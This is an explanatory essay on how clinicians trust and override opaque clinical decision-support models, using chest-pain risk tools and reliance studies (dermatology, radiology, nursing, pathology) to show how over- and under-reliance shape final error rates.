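# How clinicians trust and override opaque decision-support models

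## What is an opaque decision-support model, and what counts as overriding it?

Clinical decision support is software or a printed aid that advises a clinician about a particular patient. The advice may concern a diagnosis, a level of risk, a drug dose or the likely response to a treatment. A transparent rule is a score, checklist or decision tree short enough for its user to read, apply by hand and check step by step. An opaque model, or black box, is one whose user cannot see how it got from the patient's data to its recommendation.

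Clinicians can usually act against a model's advice, so its effect on patients depends on how often its recommendations are right and on which ones clinicians follow. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that a black box makes it harder for users to know when to rely on the output and when to rely on their own judgement.

### One patient, four aids

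A 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with two hours of chest pain. He smokes and takes tablets for high blood pressure, but he has never had heart disease. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is normal, and so is his first blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. In this invented case, the doctor must decide how closely to watch him, and she might use any of four real decision aids.

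One is a printed decision tree for choosing between the coronary care unit and a regular nursing bed. *The power of simplicity* (Raab and Gigerenzer, 2015) describes the tree, which two researchers at the University of Michigan developed. The doctor asks whether the ECG shows changes in the ST segment, a stretch of the tracing that can shift when heart muscle is short of blood. If it does, the patient goes to coronary care. If not, she asks whether chest pain is the main complaint. If it isn't, the patient gets a regular bed. If it is, she checks for any of a few other factors, such as an earlier heart attack or the use of nitroglycerin for chest pain. For this man the answers are no, yes and no, so he gets a regular bed. The tree has four endings, compared with eight for a full tree over three yes/no questions. The doctor can retrace all of it in seconds and see that his age plays no part.

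A points score takes slightly more work to calculate. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* describes the HEART score, which gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. Under the scoring table in *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*, this man gets 1 point each for a moderately suspicious history, an age between 45 and 65, and having one or two risk factors, and 0 for the ECG and troponin, for a total of 3. Totals of 0 to 3 count as low risk, and about 0.9% of patients in that band died, had a heart attack or needed a procedure on their coronary arteries within six weeks.

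If the doctor had found his history "highly suspicious", the total would be 4, in a band with a 12% risk. *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk*, a single-site validation study, notes that the history item has no clear criteria and depends on the clinician's overall impression. It also cites studies in which the score missed serious events in up to 3.3% of patients scoring exactly 3, above the 2% that emergency doctors generally accept. So a transparent rule can still contain a judgement on which two readers differ, but they can at least find the item they disagree about.

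To use a machine-learned risk score, the doctor types in the findings and reads off a number. Doudesis, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, built one called CoDE-ACS, which runs from 0 to 100 and corresponds to the patient's probability of a heart attack. It combines the troponin level with twelve other variables, including age, sex, hours since the pain began, heart rate, kidney function and haemoglobin. A score below 3 means low probability, 61 or more means high, and anything between calls for a second troponin test. Suppose this man scores 7. The doctor also sees predictive values, which show how often such a reading proves correct, but not why he scored 7 rather than 2. The software computes the number with an ensemble of decision trees, each fitted during training to correct the errors of the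 trees before it. The trees' weights add up to a sum $s$, and the probability is $1/(1+\exp(-s))$. Although a doctor might be able to read any single tree, she could not interpret the sum, at least with a patient waiting.

A doctor can use a language model, software that generates text in reply to text, without filling in a form. The doctor types a few sentences and gets back a paragraph with a risk estimate, some reasons and perhaps a suggestion to repeat the troponin test. The reasons appear to show how the model reached its estimate. Heston and Lewis (2024), in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, tested whether such explanations were consistent. They simulated 10,000 patients using the five HEART items, gave the same file to ChatGPT-4 in five separate sessions, and asked each time for risk scores and the weight given to each item.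 The model's score differed from the HEART score in 48% of cases. In a parallel test on TIMI, a seven-item cardiac risk score, the weight on recent aspirin use ranged from −0.35 in one session to 0.70 in another, so aspirin use lowered a patient's estimated risk in one session and raised it in the other.

Those rates come from a September 2023 model version and are no guide to current systems. Some of the disagreement may also be an artefact, since Heston and Lewis had to collect the scores on a 0–100 scale and convert them. Nor is a score necessarily wrong because it differs from HEART. The narrower finding that matters here is that a doctor reading a single reply could not tell that the model would weigh the aspirin differently in the next session.

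### Three sources of opacity

CoDE-ACS is opaque because it is complex. Doudesis and colleagues published the method and the list of inputs, but a cardiologist who had both still could not follow the calculation for one patient by reading it. She can get a post-hoc explanation, which a second procedure produces after the fact, such as a heat map or a list of influential factors. Hildt discusses LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one prediction of a complex model, and warns that LIME's output may not accurately represent how the original model works.

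Secrecy can make even the HEART score opaque. Suppose a company sold it as software that took in the five items and displayed only "low risk". The arithmetic would still be simple, but clinicians couldn't check it. The company could remove this opacity by publishing the scoring table, whereas publishing a model that is opaque because of its size would not make it understandable.

Finally, a readable model can be opaque because nobody has explained it to the people who use it. Before the Michigan tree, doctors had the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, which turns seven clinical and ECG variables into a probability (Hagen, 1997). They were given a chart of some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator, and Raab and Gigerenzer report that the doctors disliked using a tool they did not understand. Explanation seems to have mattered more than the chart did. In Green and Mehr's *What alters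 physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997), the odds that trainee doctors at a rural hospital would choose coronary care fell by about five-sixths after they heard the instrument described at a departmental conference, at least six months before they received the charts in the trial. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else at the hospital may have contributed.

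Hildt reports a similar division by Jenna Burrell, who lists secrecy, complexity and "technical illiteracy", meaning that the user lacks the specialist knowledge to understand an algorithm. Technical illiteracy is close to the unexplained model but attributes the problem to the user's lack of knowledge. The trainees in Green and Mehr's study needed somebody to describe the tool to them rather than a course in statistics.

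The distinction matters because each source of opacity has a different remedy. The remedy is teaching when nobody has explained the model to its users, disclosure when the vendor keeps it secret, and either a simpler model or an approximate explanation when it is too complex to understand. A commercial neural network can be opaque in all three ways, and publishing its code would then remove only the secrecy.

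### What counts as an override

An override is a clinician's decision to act against a recommendation after seeing it. If a doctor sees a low-risk HEART score, considers it, and admits the patient anyway because he looks grey and is sweating, she has overridden the score.

Several other actions can look like overrides in the hospital's records. A doctor who closes an alert by reflex, without taking in what it recommends, has ignored it, because she made no judgement about the advice. A doctor who never opens the tool has received no recommendation to override, although she may still have learned from the tool. Green and Mehr found that the trainees matched the instrument's best accuracy whether or not they used it. A doctor who phones a cardiologist and follows his advice has deferred to a colleague. If he knew the score and decided against it, he overrode it. If he didn't know the score,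 he gave a separate opinion, and she overrode the score only if she weighed the two and chose his.

A trial at Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre, which Hildt recounts, shows why it matters whether clinicians override an alert or ignore it. Software transcribed emergency calls live and alerted the dispatcher when its model classified a call as a cardiac arrest. It gave no reasons, and dispatchers could agree, disagree or ignore it. The model detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more than those working without them. Hildt concludes that dispatchers tended to neglect the alerts, and adds that no study had investigated why. They may have weighed each alert against what they were hearing and rejected it, with some reason given the fairly high number of false alerts, or they may have barely noticed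 it while guiding the caller. Better evidence of the model's accuracy might change the behaviour of dispatchers who were overriding the alerts, while a louder or better-timed alert would be the more obvious thing to try for those who were ignoring them.

### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is a clinician's belief that a system's advice is good enough to act on, while reliance is what she does with the advice. The two can easily differ. Raab and Gigerenzer describe a Michigan hospital whose doctors, wary of lawsuits, sent about 90% of chest-pain patients to coronary care, although only about 25% had a coronary problem that warranted it. A doctor under that pressure could fully believe a low-risk reading and still admit the patient. In a crowded department, another doctor might doubt the same reading but discharge the patient because no bed is free. Researchers who inferred reliance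 from a questionnaire about trust would be wrong about both doctors.

Advice can be right or wrong, and a clinician can follow it or override it. The good outcomes are following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, call the ability to do both "appropriate reliance". Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and overriding right advice is under-reliance. Researchers have documented both failures in medicine, at rates that vary widely with the task and the user.

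Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. It is one cause of over-reliance, but over-reliance can also occur without it. If a laboratory mix-up gives the man someone else's troponin result, the model may classify him as safe and the doctor may agree. She has then followed wrong advice without automation bias, because the evidence she had also suggested that he was safe.

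All of this assumes that someone can tell right advice from wrong. A risk estimate of 12% can be correct even if the patient turns out to be well, so to classify the advice, researchers have to translate it into an action or a diagnosis and compare that with a reference standard. For CoDE-ACS, two clinicians independently reviewed each case in the Scottish data used to develop the model, and a third settled their disagreements.

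### Counting the final errors

Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong recommendations that the clinician overrides, and $f$ the share of right recommendations that she overrides. The share of decisions that end in error is then

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f.$$

The left-hand term is over-reliance, and the right-hand term is under-reliance. The formula assumes there are only two options, such as admit or discharge, so overriding wrong advice always produces the right answer.

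Suppose a model issues 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. The clinician overrides 60 of the wrong ones, so $d = 0.6$, and 90 of the 900 right ones, so $f = 0.1$.

| | She follows | She overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right recommendations | 810 correct decisions | 90 errors (under-reliance) |
| 100 wrong recommendations | 40 errors (over-reliance) | 60 correct decisions |

The clinician ends with 130 errors, compared with 100 if she had followed every recommendation. She caught most of the model's mistakes, but right recommendations outnumbered wrong ones nine to one, so a modest rate of needless overrides added more errors than her correct overrides prevented.

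A third option, such as keeping the patient for observation, can only increase the number of errors, because she may replace one wrong answer with another. If she did that in 12 of her 60 justified overrides, she would end with 142 errors.

Overriding reduces errors only when $ed$ exceeds $(1-e)f$. At an error rate of 10%, she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. Even within a single model, the ratio she needs depends heavily on the recommendation. When Doudesis and colleagues tested CoDE-ACS on 10,286 patients from other cohorts, 99.6% of low-probability readings at presentation were correct, against 75.5% of high-probability ones. A clinician with the same $d$ and $f$ as before would raise the number of errors in 1,000 low-probability readings from 4 to about 101, and cut the number in 1,000 high-probability readings from 245 to about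 174.

The formula also gives every error the same weight, although clinicians consider some errors much worse than others. Most of those 101 errors would be unnecessary hospital stays, and a doctor might accept many of them to avoid sending home one patient who is having a heart attack. When the harms are this unequal, the two terms need separate weights before they are added.

Hospitals can easily count how often staff override a system. In the worked example the rate is 15%, or 150 overrides in 1,000. If $r$ is that rate, the share of final errors is $e + r - 2ed$, which still depends on $d$. With the same 150 overrides, 50 errors would remain if all 100 wrong recommendations were overridden, 250 if none were, and 220 on average if the clinician overrode at random. A hospital therefore can't tell from the override rate alone whether a clinician is making patients safer. It also has to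 establish afterwards which recommendations were right, including the ones that nobody questioned at the time.

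## How does a clinician decide whether to follow a recommendation?

A clinician who receives a model's recommendation notices it, compares it with her own view, judges whether it is plausible, decides whether to check it, and acts. She may do this in a few seconds or skip a step. The model's opacity makes each step harder in a different way.

In another invented case, a 63-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest discomfort. A model that uses the hospital's electronic record recommends sending her home. She has just told the doctor about a heart attack she had six years ago while living abroad, which nobody has entered in the record. The doctor would admit her. If the doctor were using the Michigan decision tree, she would answer the question about earlier heart attacks herself, and a "yes" would send the patient to coronary care. The doctor can't tell whether the opaque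 model's calculation included the heart attack.

Most of the evidence on these steps comes from interviews and mock-ups, so it concerns what clinicians expect to do. Less evidence comes from the field. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, covers 20 studies, and researchers tested the tool live or prospectively in only eight.

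### Noticing the advice

A hospital can display advice automatically or leave clinicians to open it. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, showed pairs of mock alerts to 11 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and 10 preferred the version they could choose to open. The paired alerts differed in several features, so some of the 10 may have been reacting to the wording. Advice that clinicians open themselves doesn't interrupt them, but they have to remember it and find time for it.

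A trial in a busy emergency department suggests that doctors often don't reach this decision because they don't open the software. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial's report in *Nature Medicine*. Doctors in one of two parallel units had access to SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several large language models, and the researchers followed 1,138 patients over four weeks. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study period. The odds that a doctor would open the software also fell by 28% with each additional hour of a shift. If that rate held for a whole shift, a doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start would have about a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

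Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but other things also change as a shift goes on. Patients accumulate, and late in a shift a doctor may be finishing cases she has already made up her mind about. The decline over the four weeks could also reflect fading novelty, or doctors learning that the tool rarely changed what they did. They hadn't stopped using it altogether, and the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

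Patients in both units of the trial stayed 4.9 hours on average, and a 9.4-minute reduction in consultation time could have been due to chance. In July, Technion UK (2026) had reported much larger gains for Shaked, apparently the same system, at Rambam hospital in Haifa. Its developers said it cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. The trial measured slightly different outcomes, but it at least had a comparison unit.

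Clinicians' use of a decision-support tool can increase over time. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that staff at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya used a language-model tool in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. Uptake rose over those months, and by September it exceeded 60% at seven of the clinics but was still only a little over 40% at two others.

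Opacity probably matters least at this step, but it does make it harder to judge whether a model is worth consulting. A doctor who knows the questions in the Michigan tree can tell beforehand whether it will add anything. She has to open an opaque model to find out, and at the end of a long shift that effort may be enough to stop her.

### Comparing the advice with one's own view

Clinicians tend to start from the findings they would have used anyway. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed a prototype to 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The prototype displayed the risk that a patient's treatment would stop controlling the virus, using three made-up cases with fixed risk levels. Clinical staff looked first at the viral load and the count of CD4 cells, the immune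 cells that HIV destroys. One "went straight to the numbers" because she was used to them. Staff also wanted the model to include factors that laboratory tests don't measure, such as whether the patient had a home where medicines could be delivered, insurance to pay for them, and a family that had remained supportive after the diagnosis.

A clinician can compare a model's advice with her own view only if she reads enough of it to see where the two differ. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through difficult written cases with language models. The clinicians entered detailed patient information but scanned each reply for a single confirming cue, which could easily lead them to miss a disagreement. They engaged more closely when the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical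 note, or laid out its reasoning visually.

Clinicians also trust a tool more when it agrees with them. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units, and 12 of them linked trust to how well a tool's output fitted their own understanding of the patient. This is reasonable, since a clinician and a tool that are both fairly accurate are usually right when they agree. But a clinician learns little about a tool from cases in which it matched her own opinion, unless she later finds out what happened to the patients.

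The woman's doctor most needs to know which inputs the model used. If they included the earlier heart attack, the recommendation already accounts for it, and the doctor shouldn't count it again. If they didn't, the doctor knows something that could change the recommendation. She could learn from a published list of variables, like the one for CoDE-ACS, whether the model takes earlier heart attacks as an input, but not whether this patient's entry was blank. When a vendor keeps the list secret, she doesn't even know whether the model considers earlier heart attacks.

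A vendor could fix much of this by displaying the values used in the calculation and their dates, even if nobody could follow the calculation itself. Clinicians in both American studies asked for something similar. One participant in the HIV study, imagining an entry that read "injection drug use 2022", wanted to know when the information dated from. A nurse at Emory said that trust would be higher if the system showed who had entered the original information.

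### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose the doctor and the model each choose between admitting and discharging. The doctor is right about 80% of patients and the model about 90%. Their errors are independent, so the model is equally likely to err on the patients she gets right and the ones she gets wrong. The model's accuracy falls to 70% for patients whose record lacks an important entry, such as this woman's heart attack.

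| Per 100 patients | Record complete | Entry missing |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 56 |
| Only the model right | 18 | 14 |
| Only the doctor right | 8 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 6 |

When the record is complete, the doctor and the model disagree about 26 patients, and the model is right about 18 of them (69%). When one entry is missing, they disagree about 38, and the model is right about 14 (37%). The doctor should therefore follow the model when the record is complete and override it when that entry is missing, although the disagreement looks the same to her in both cases.

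In general, if $c$ is the clinician's accuracy and $m$ the model's, the chance that the model is right when they disagree is

$$\frac{m(1-c)}{m(1-c)+c(1-m)},$$

which is above one half exactly when $m$ is greater than $c$. So she should side with whichever of them is more accurate *for this kind of patient*, and the model's overall accuracy doesn't tell her that.

Now suppose the entry is missing for half of the patients and she can't tell which half. The model's average accuracy is then 80%, the same as hers, so when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If she could see which records were incomplete, she would follow the model on the complete ones and her own judgment on the rest, and get 85% right instead of 80%.

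Her own 80% accuracy is also an average. If she is right 95% of the time when she feels as sure as she does about this woman, then even a model with 90% accuracy is right in only 32% of their disagreements. Considering how sure she feels helps only if her confidence is a good guide to her accuracy, which she may never have had a chance to test.

It is a strong assumption that the doctor and the model make errors independently. They often work from the same record, so an error in it can mislead both. An emergency physician told Darla and colleagues that there is "a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs". Unusual presentations may be hard for both to diagnose, and a model trained on past diagnoses can reproduce the mistakes in them. A doctor who reads the model's advice before forming her own view is also less independent of it.

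Suppose the doctor and the model are both wrong about six patients in 100 with complete records, instead of two, while their accuracies stay at 80% and 90%. They then disagree about only 18 patients, and the model is right about 14 of them, or 78%. So shared errors strengthen the case for siding with the more accurate party in a disagreement. But when the doctor and the model agree, they are now wrong about 7% of the time rather than just under 3%, and nothing about those cases prompts her to look again.

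### Judging whether the advice is plausible

A black box "needs to at least make logical sense", the same emergency physician said. A doctor can apply that test to every step of a transparent rule, but only to the conclusion of an opaque model. Checking only the conclusion is a poor filter because it lets through wrong advice that seems ordinary and rejects correct advice that seems surprising. Advice to send home a woman with mild discomfort and no recorded heart disease, for example, would seem ordinary even if it were wrong. *Critical Engagement* (2025), a paper on the ethics of medical AI, defends transparent models partly because practitioners who can see the reasons for a recommendation can consider how those reasons bear on their own judgement, and then keep or change that judgement.

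Post-hoc explanations give the doctor some reasons to assess, though not necessarily the ones that produced the recommendation. Rahman and colleagues studied how clinicians respond when two explanation methods disagree. They showed their interviewees two patients whose deterioration a model had correctly predicted, along with the three main factors each method identified. For one patient, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while none of the other method's factors did. The disagreement did not much trouble the clinicians, provided the prediction was accurate. A senior nurse said they would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was "not that great".

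For that kind of alert, the nurse's attitude makes sense. If the warning is false, somebody goes to the bedside and will probably discover the mistake when examining the patient. The same attitude is much less safe when the tool advises sending a patient home, since there may be no further examination. Both predictions in the exercise were also correct, which a clinician using the tool on a ward would not know in advance.

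Rahman and colleagues conclude from their interviews that explanations matter most when a tool is new and matter less once clinicians have seen it perform well. This seems likely, but it is the interviewees' prediction rather than an observed change. Eleven of the fourteen had used decision support that was not AI-driven, and the other three had no experience with computer-based tools. Familiarity can also mislead. In the worked example, a doctor who had watched the model get nine patients in ten right would have good reason to trust it, but she would still be wrong to follow it for a patient whose record was missing the crucial entry.

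Senior staff may think explanations are for other people. A senior nurse in the Australian study thought junior staff needed them more. In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage* (2022), where a researcher simulated an automated system, emergency physicians were reluctant to include themselves among the clinicians who would benefit from its suggestions. Experienced clinicians may well be right that others need this help more, but their own opinion is weak evidence of that.

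Of 57 clinicians who answered the Emory questionnaire in early 2025, 79% agreed that understanding AI outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues take the gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency. But the two statements are about different things, and 35 of the 57 had never used AI in clinical practice. The gap does not show that explanations would lead doubtful clinicians to trust AI. It is even weaker evidence that explanations would improve their decisions, which would have to be tested in an experiment.

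### Deciding whether to check

Checking whether a recommendation is right takes time, for example to repeat the troponin test, call a colleague or track down records from abroad. Clinicians can't do this for every patient, so they need a way to choose when to check. One participant in the HIV study would open an explanation if the model rated a patient as high-risk and the participant's own impression was moderate or low, but probably not if the two matched. Wu and colleagues draw a general conclusion from this. One person is weak evidence for it, though Rahman and colleagues describe senior clinicians in much the same way.

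In the worked example with complete records, the model errs on 10 patients in 100, and eight of those errors fall among the 26 disagreements. The doctor could therefore catch most of the model's errors by checking only the disagreements, about a quarter of the patients. With the shared errors described above, only four of the ten errors fall among the disagreements, so the doctor would miss the other six.

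Some clinicians say they verify everything. A nurse at Emory trusted AI "50%" and still went through the reasoning each time. Verifying everything is safe, but it takes about as long as deciding without the model. Unlike a transparent rule, an opaque model gives a doctor no particular place to start checking, so she may have to choose between repeating the whole assessment and not checking at all.

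Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed radiologists facing that choice in three departments of a major US hospital, which used AI tools for breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department consistently incorporated the results into their final judgements, and they did so by making an effort to relate the tool's findings to their own. The tools are now old, but clinicians still have to make that effort, and the emergency-department trial suggests that busy doctors may have little time for it.

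Training could reduce the effort by teaching clinicians where a tool tends to fail. Among the 22 Emory respondents who had used AI in practice, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier and 12 named a lack of trust.

### Acting on the advice

Even when the doctor is fairly sure whether she or the model is right, she has to weigh the harm of each mistake. Suppose sending home a patient who needs a bed is ten times as bad as admitting one who doesn't. She should then admit anyone whose chance of needing a bed is above one in eleven, or about 9%.

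Suppose also that one in ten patients like this woman needs a bed, and that the doctor and the model are each as accurate on patients who need one as on those who don't. If the model recommends discharge but the doctor would admit, the chance that the patient needs a bed is about 5% when the record is complete and 16% when the entry is missing. The threshold lies between these figures, so the doctor should discharge the patient if the record is complete and admit her if it isn't. A doctor who can't tell whether the record is complete, and thinks both cases equally likely, would put the chance at 10% and admit. That is the right decision given what she knows, but she will admit some patients she could have sent home if the model had displayed its inputs. Fear of blame may also lead her to admit.

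Clinicians seem to trust AI less when a mistake could do more harm. In the Emory survey, 75% would trust it for a stable ward patient, 47% for a deteriorating one, and 44% for a critically ill patient or an emergency patient without a diagnosis. But when the researchers took five of the clinicians through a case of septic shock, those five were more receptive to AI for the harder choices, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure, than for routine ones, such as the initial fluids. Five people are too few to establish much, and the two findings may be compatible. A doctor could doubt a tool more when the patient is very sick and still want its advice when no protocol covers the decision.

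Some advice gives the clinician nothing to act on. One participant in the HIV study wanted "something to intervene on" and had no use for a risk estimate, because the viral load already showed the risk. Another wanted to see the factors behind the number, and would prioritize transport if it accounted for half of a patient's risk. An opaque model that reports only a percentage doesn't help the clinician decide whether to arrange transport or change the prescription.

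A list of contributing factors would help, but clinicians could misread it. A factor's share of the prediction can differ from the share of the risk that fixing it would remove. For example, patients who lack transport to the clinic may also be poor or depressed, and a model's transport variable can capture the effects of those problems too. A free ride would then get the patient to his appointment but leave much of his risk unchanged.

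## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

Clinicians make both mistakes often, but the reported rates vary too much for any single figure to be useful. In one recent experiment, when dermatologists started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, they gave up their answer 14% of the time. In another, a group of mostly nurses accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations they saw. Some of this difference comes from the clinicians and the tasks, but much of it comes from what the researchers counted.

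In most of the experiments, researchers pick cases whose answers they know, show clinicians advice that is wrong for some of the cases, and record what the clinicians decide. The researchers usually set the advice's error rate far higher than a hospital would tolerate, because otherwise they would observe too few errors.

### Early experiments with planted errors

For *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to radiologists and to physicians in internal and emergency medicine. They labelled the advice as coming from either an AI system or a fellow radiologist, and some of it was wrong. The wrong advice misled both groups under either label, and it misled the non-radiologists more. Since it had the same effect when attributed to a colleague, ordinary deference to a plausible second opinion would be enough to explain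 the result, without automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) found a much larger effect. In the study, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested the right category for the first 10 mammograms and the wrong one for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

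Those drops overstate the harm, because they compare readers whom the advice misled with readers whom it helped, rather than with radiologists working without advice. Picking a neighbouring category also counted as an error, so not every error would have been a missed cancer.

A tool can be beneficial overall even if clinicians handle its wrong advice poorly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial, in which about 106,000 Swedish women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, with the same specificity.

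### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Later work found much less deference. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions from definitely benign to definitely malignant. Each dermatologist gave a rating, saw the AI's rating, and could then change their own. The researchers simulated the AI, told participants it was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

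The dermatologists' accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%. They would have reached 79% by copying the AI every time. The 5,352 readings break down as follows.

| First answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,847 stayed right, 6 became wrong | 487 stayed right, 82 became wrong |
| Wrong | 139 became right, 1,245 stayed wrong | 3 became right, 543 stayed wrong |

When the dermatologists started out wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). People who rarely change their minds will score well on the second measure whatever the advice is, so the 86% may not reflect good judgement. Wrong advice turned a right answer wrong slightly more often (14%) than right advice turned a wrong answer right (10%).

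The scoring may explain part of this. Ratings in the middle of the scale, between 41 and 60, counted as wrong, so a small move could turn a right answer into a wrong one, while a dermatologist who started on the wrong side had to cross the whole middle band to be counted as corrected. Some of the 1,245 who "stayed wrong" may also have been undecided rather than opposed to the advice. When Küper and colleagues measured how far each dermatologist moved towards the AI's rating, they found slightly more movement towards right advice than towards wrong advice.

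*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six simulations that followed the same sequence of steps, in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, ECGs and three sets of endoscopy recordings. The AI was about 80% accurate in the five studies for which the paper gives a figure. When the AI disagreed with a clinician's first answer, the clinician kept that answer 72% of the time, ranging from 56% for the spinal X-rays to 87% for the knee scans.

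Clinicians rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Across the six studies, the odds that they would keep a wrong answer despite right advice were roughly twice the odds that they would correct it. When they started out right and the AI was wrong, they mostly kept their answer. But the tendency to reject right advice was clear in only three of the six studies, and it was reversed in the study of spinal X-rays. That study had seven participants and 12 images, so it is weak evidence. Its readers deferred the most and also improved the most, by about nine percentage points, even though the AI was less accurate than the average reader. This could happen if they deferred mainly on the images that the AI got right.

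Cabitza and colleagues also report "appropriate reliance" of 28%, but the other 72% of cases were not all failures. When the clinician and the AI were both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence then rose. In the dermatology experiment, both were right from the start in more than half of all readings.

### Nurses who accepted half of the wrong advice

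Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found far more acceptance in a pilot study of 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation to accept or reject. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%).

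Before learning whether the advice was right, participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in the right ones. So the group had some sense of which advice was worse, yet still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Choudhury and colleagues note that this doesn't show individual participants spotting an error and then going along with it.

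The participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and won or lost points accordingly. The first wrong recommendation came after four right ones, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. They accepted wrong recommendations at a higher rate overall, so there is no obvious sign that the feedback taught them to catch errors, though the later errors may have been harder to spot.

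The study was small. Its participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody independently checked their professional licences. Half of them had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections. With those 50 excluded, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones.

Despite this over-reliance, the clinicians' overrides reduced errors. Accepting all of the tool's advice would have led to errors in 52% of decisions, but the clinicians made errors in 34%. If they followed wrong advice and rejected right advice at the same rates with a tool that was wrong 10% of the time, they would make errors in about 20% of decisions, twice as many as the tool alone. However, clinicians would probably behave differently with a better tool.

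### Persuaded, or wrong already?

The nurses didn't give their own diagnosis before seeing the recommendation, so we can't tell how many of the 374 acceptances happened because the advice persuaded the nurse, rather than because the nurse would have made the same mistake alone.

If the dermatologists' results are counted in a similar way, they look much less resistant, and most of the apparent gap between 14% and 50% disappears. They ended without the right answer in 625 of 1,115 readings (56%) after wrong advice, although in 543 of those they had already been wrong before they saw it. After right advice, the figure was 30%. The comparison is rough because it counts undecided dermatologists as wrong even though they hadn't accepted any advice.

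The 14% measures how often wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, while the nurses' 50% measures how often they accepted wrong recommendations they were supposed to check. To judge whether a tool will do harm, a hospital needs a rate like the 14%, along with the number of mistakes the tool corrects. If the hospital relies on its staff to catch the tool's errors, it needs the acceptance rate, and 50% would be alarming.

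### Pathologists and the pull of a number

Numerical advice can shift a clinician's judgement without replacing it. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a person's estimate moves towards a number they have just seen.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts on a task where anchoring could matter: estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI model's estimate. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for one method of sequencing tumour DNA.

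To measure anchoring, the researchers treated each final estimate as a weighted average:

$$\text{final estimate} = (1-w)\times\text{own estimate} + w\times\text{AI estimate}.$$

If $w$ is 0, the expert ignored the AI, and if it is 1, the expert copied it. The AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight as the expert's own first estimate. If a pathologist's first estimate is 20% and the model's estimate is 40%, a weight of just under one half gives a final estimate of a little under 30%. If the true figure is 20%, the pathologist has moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side without accepting the model's answer.

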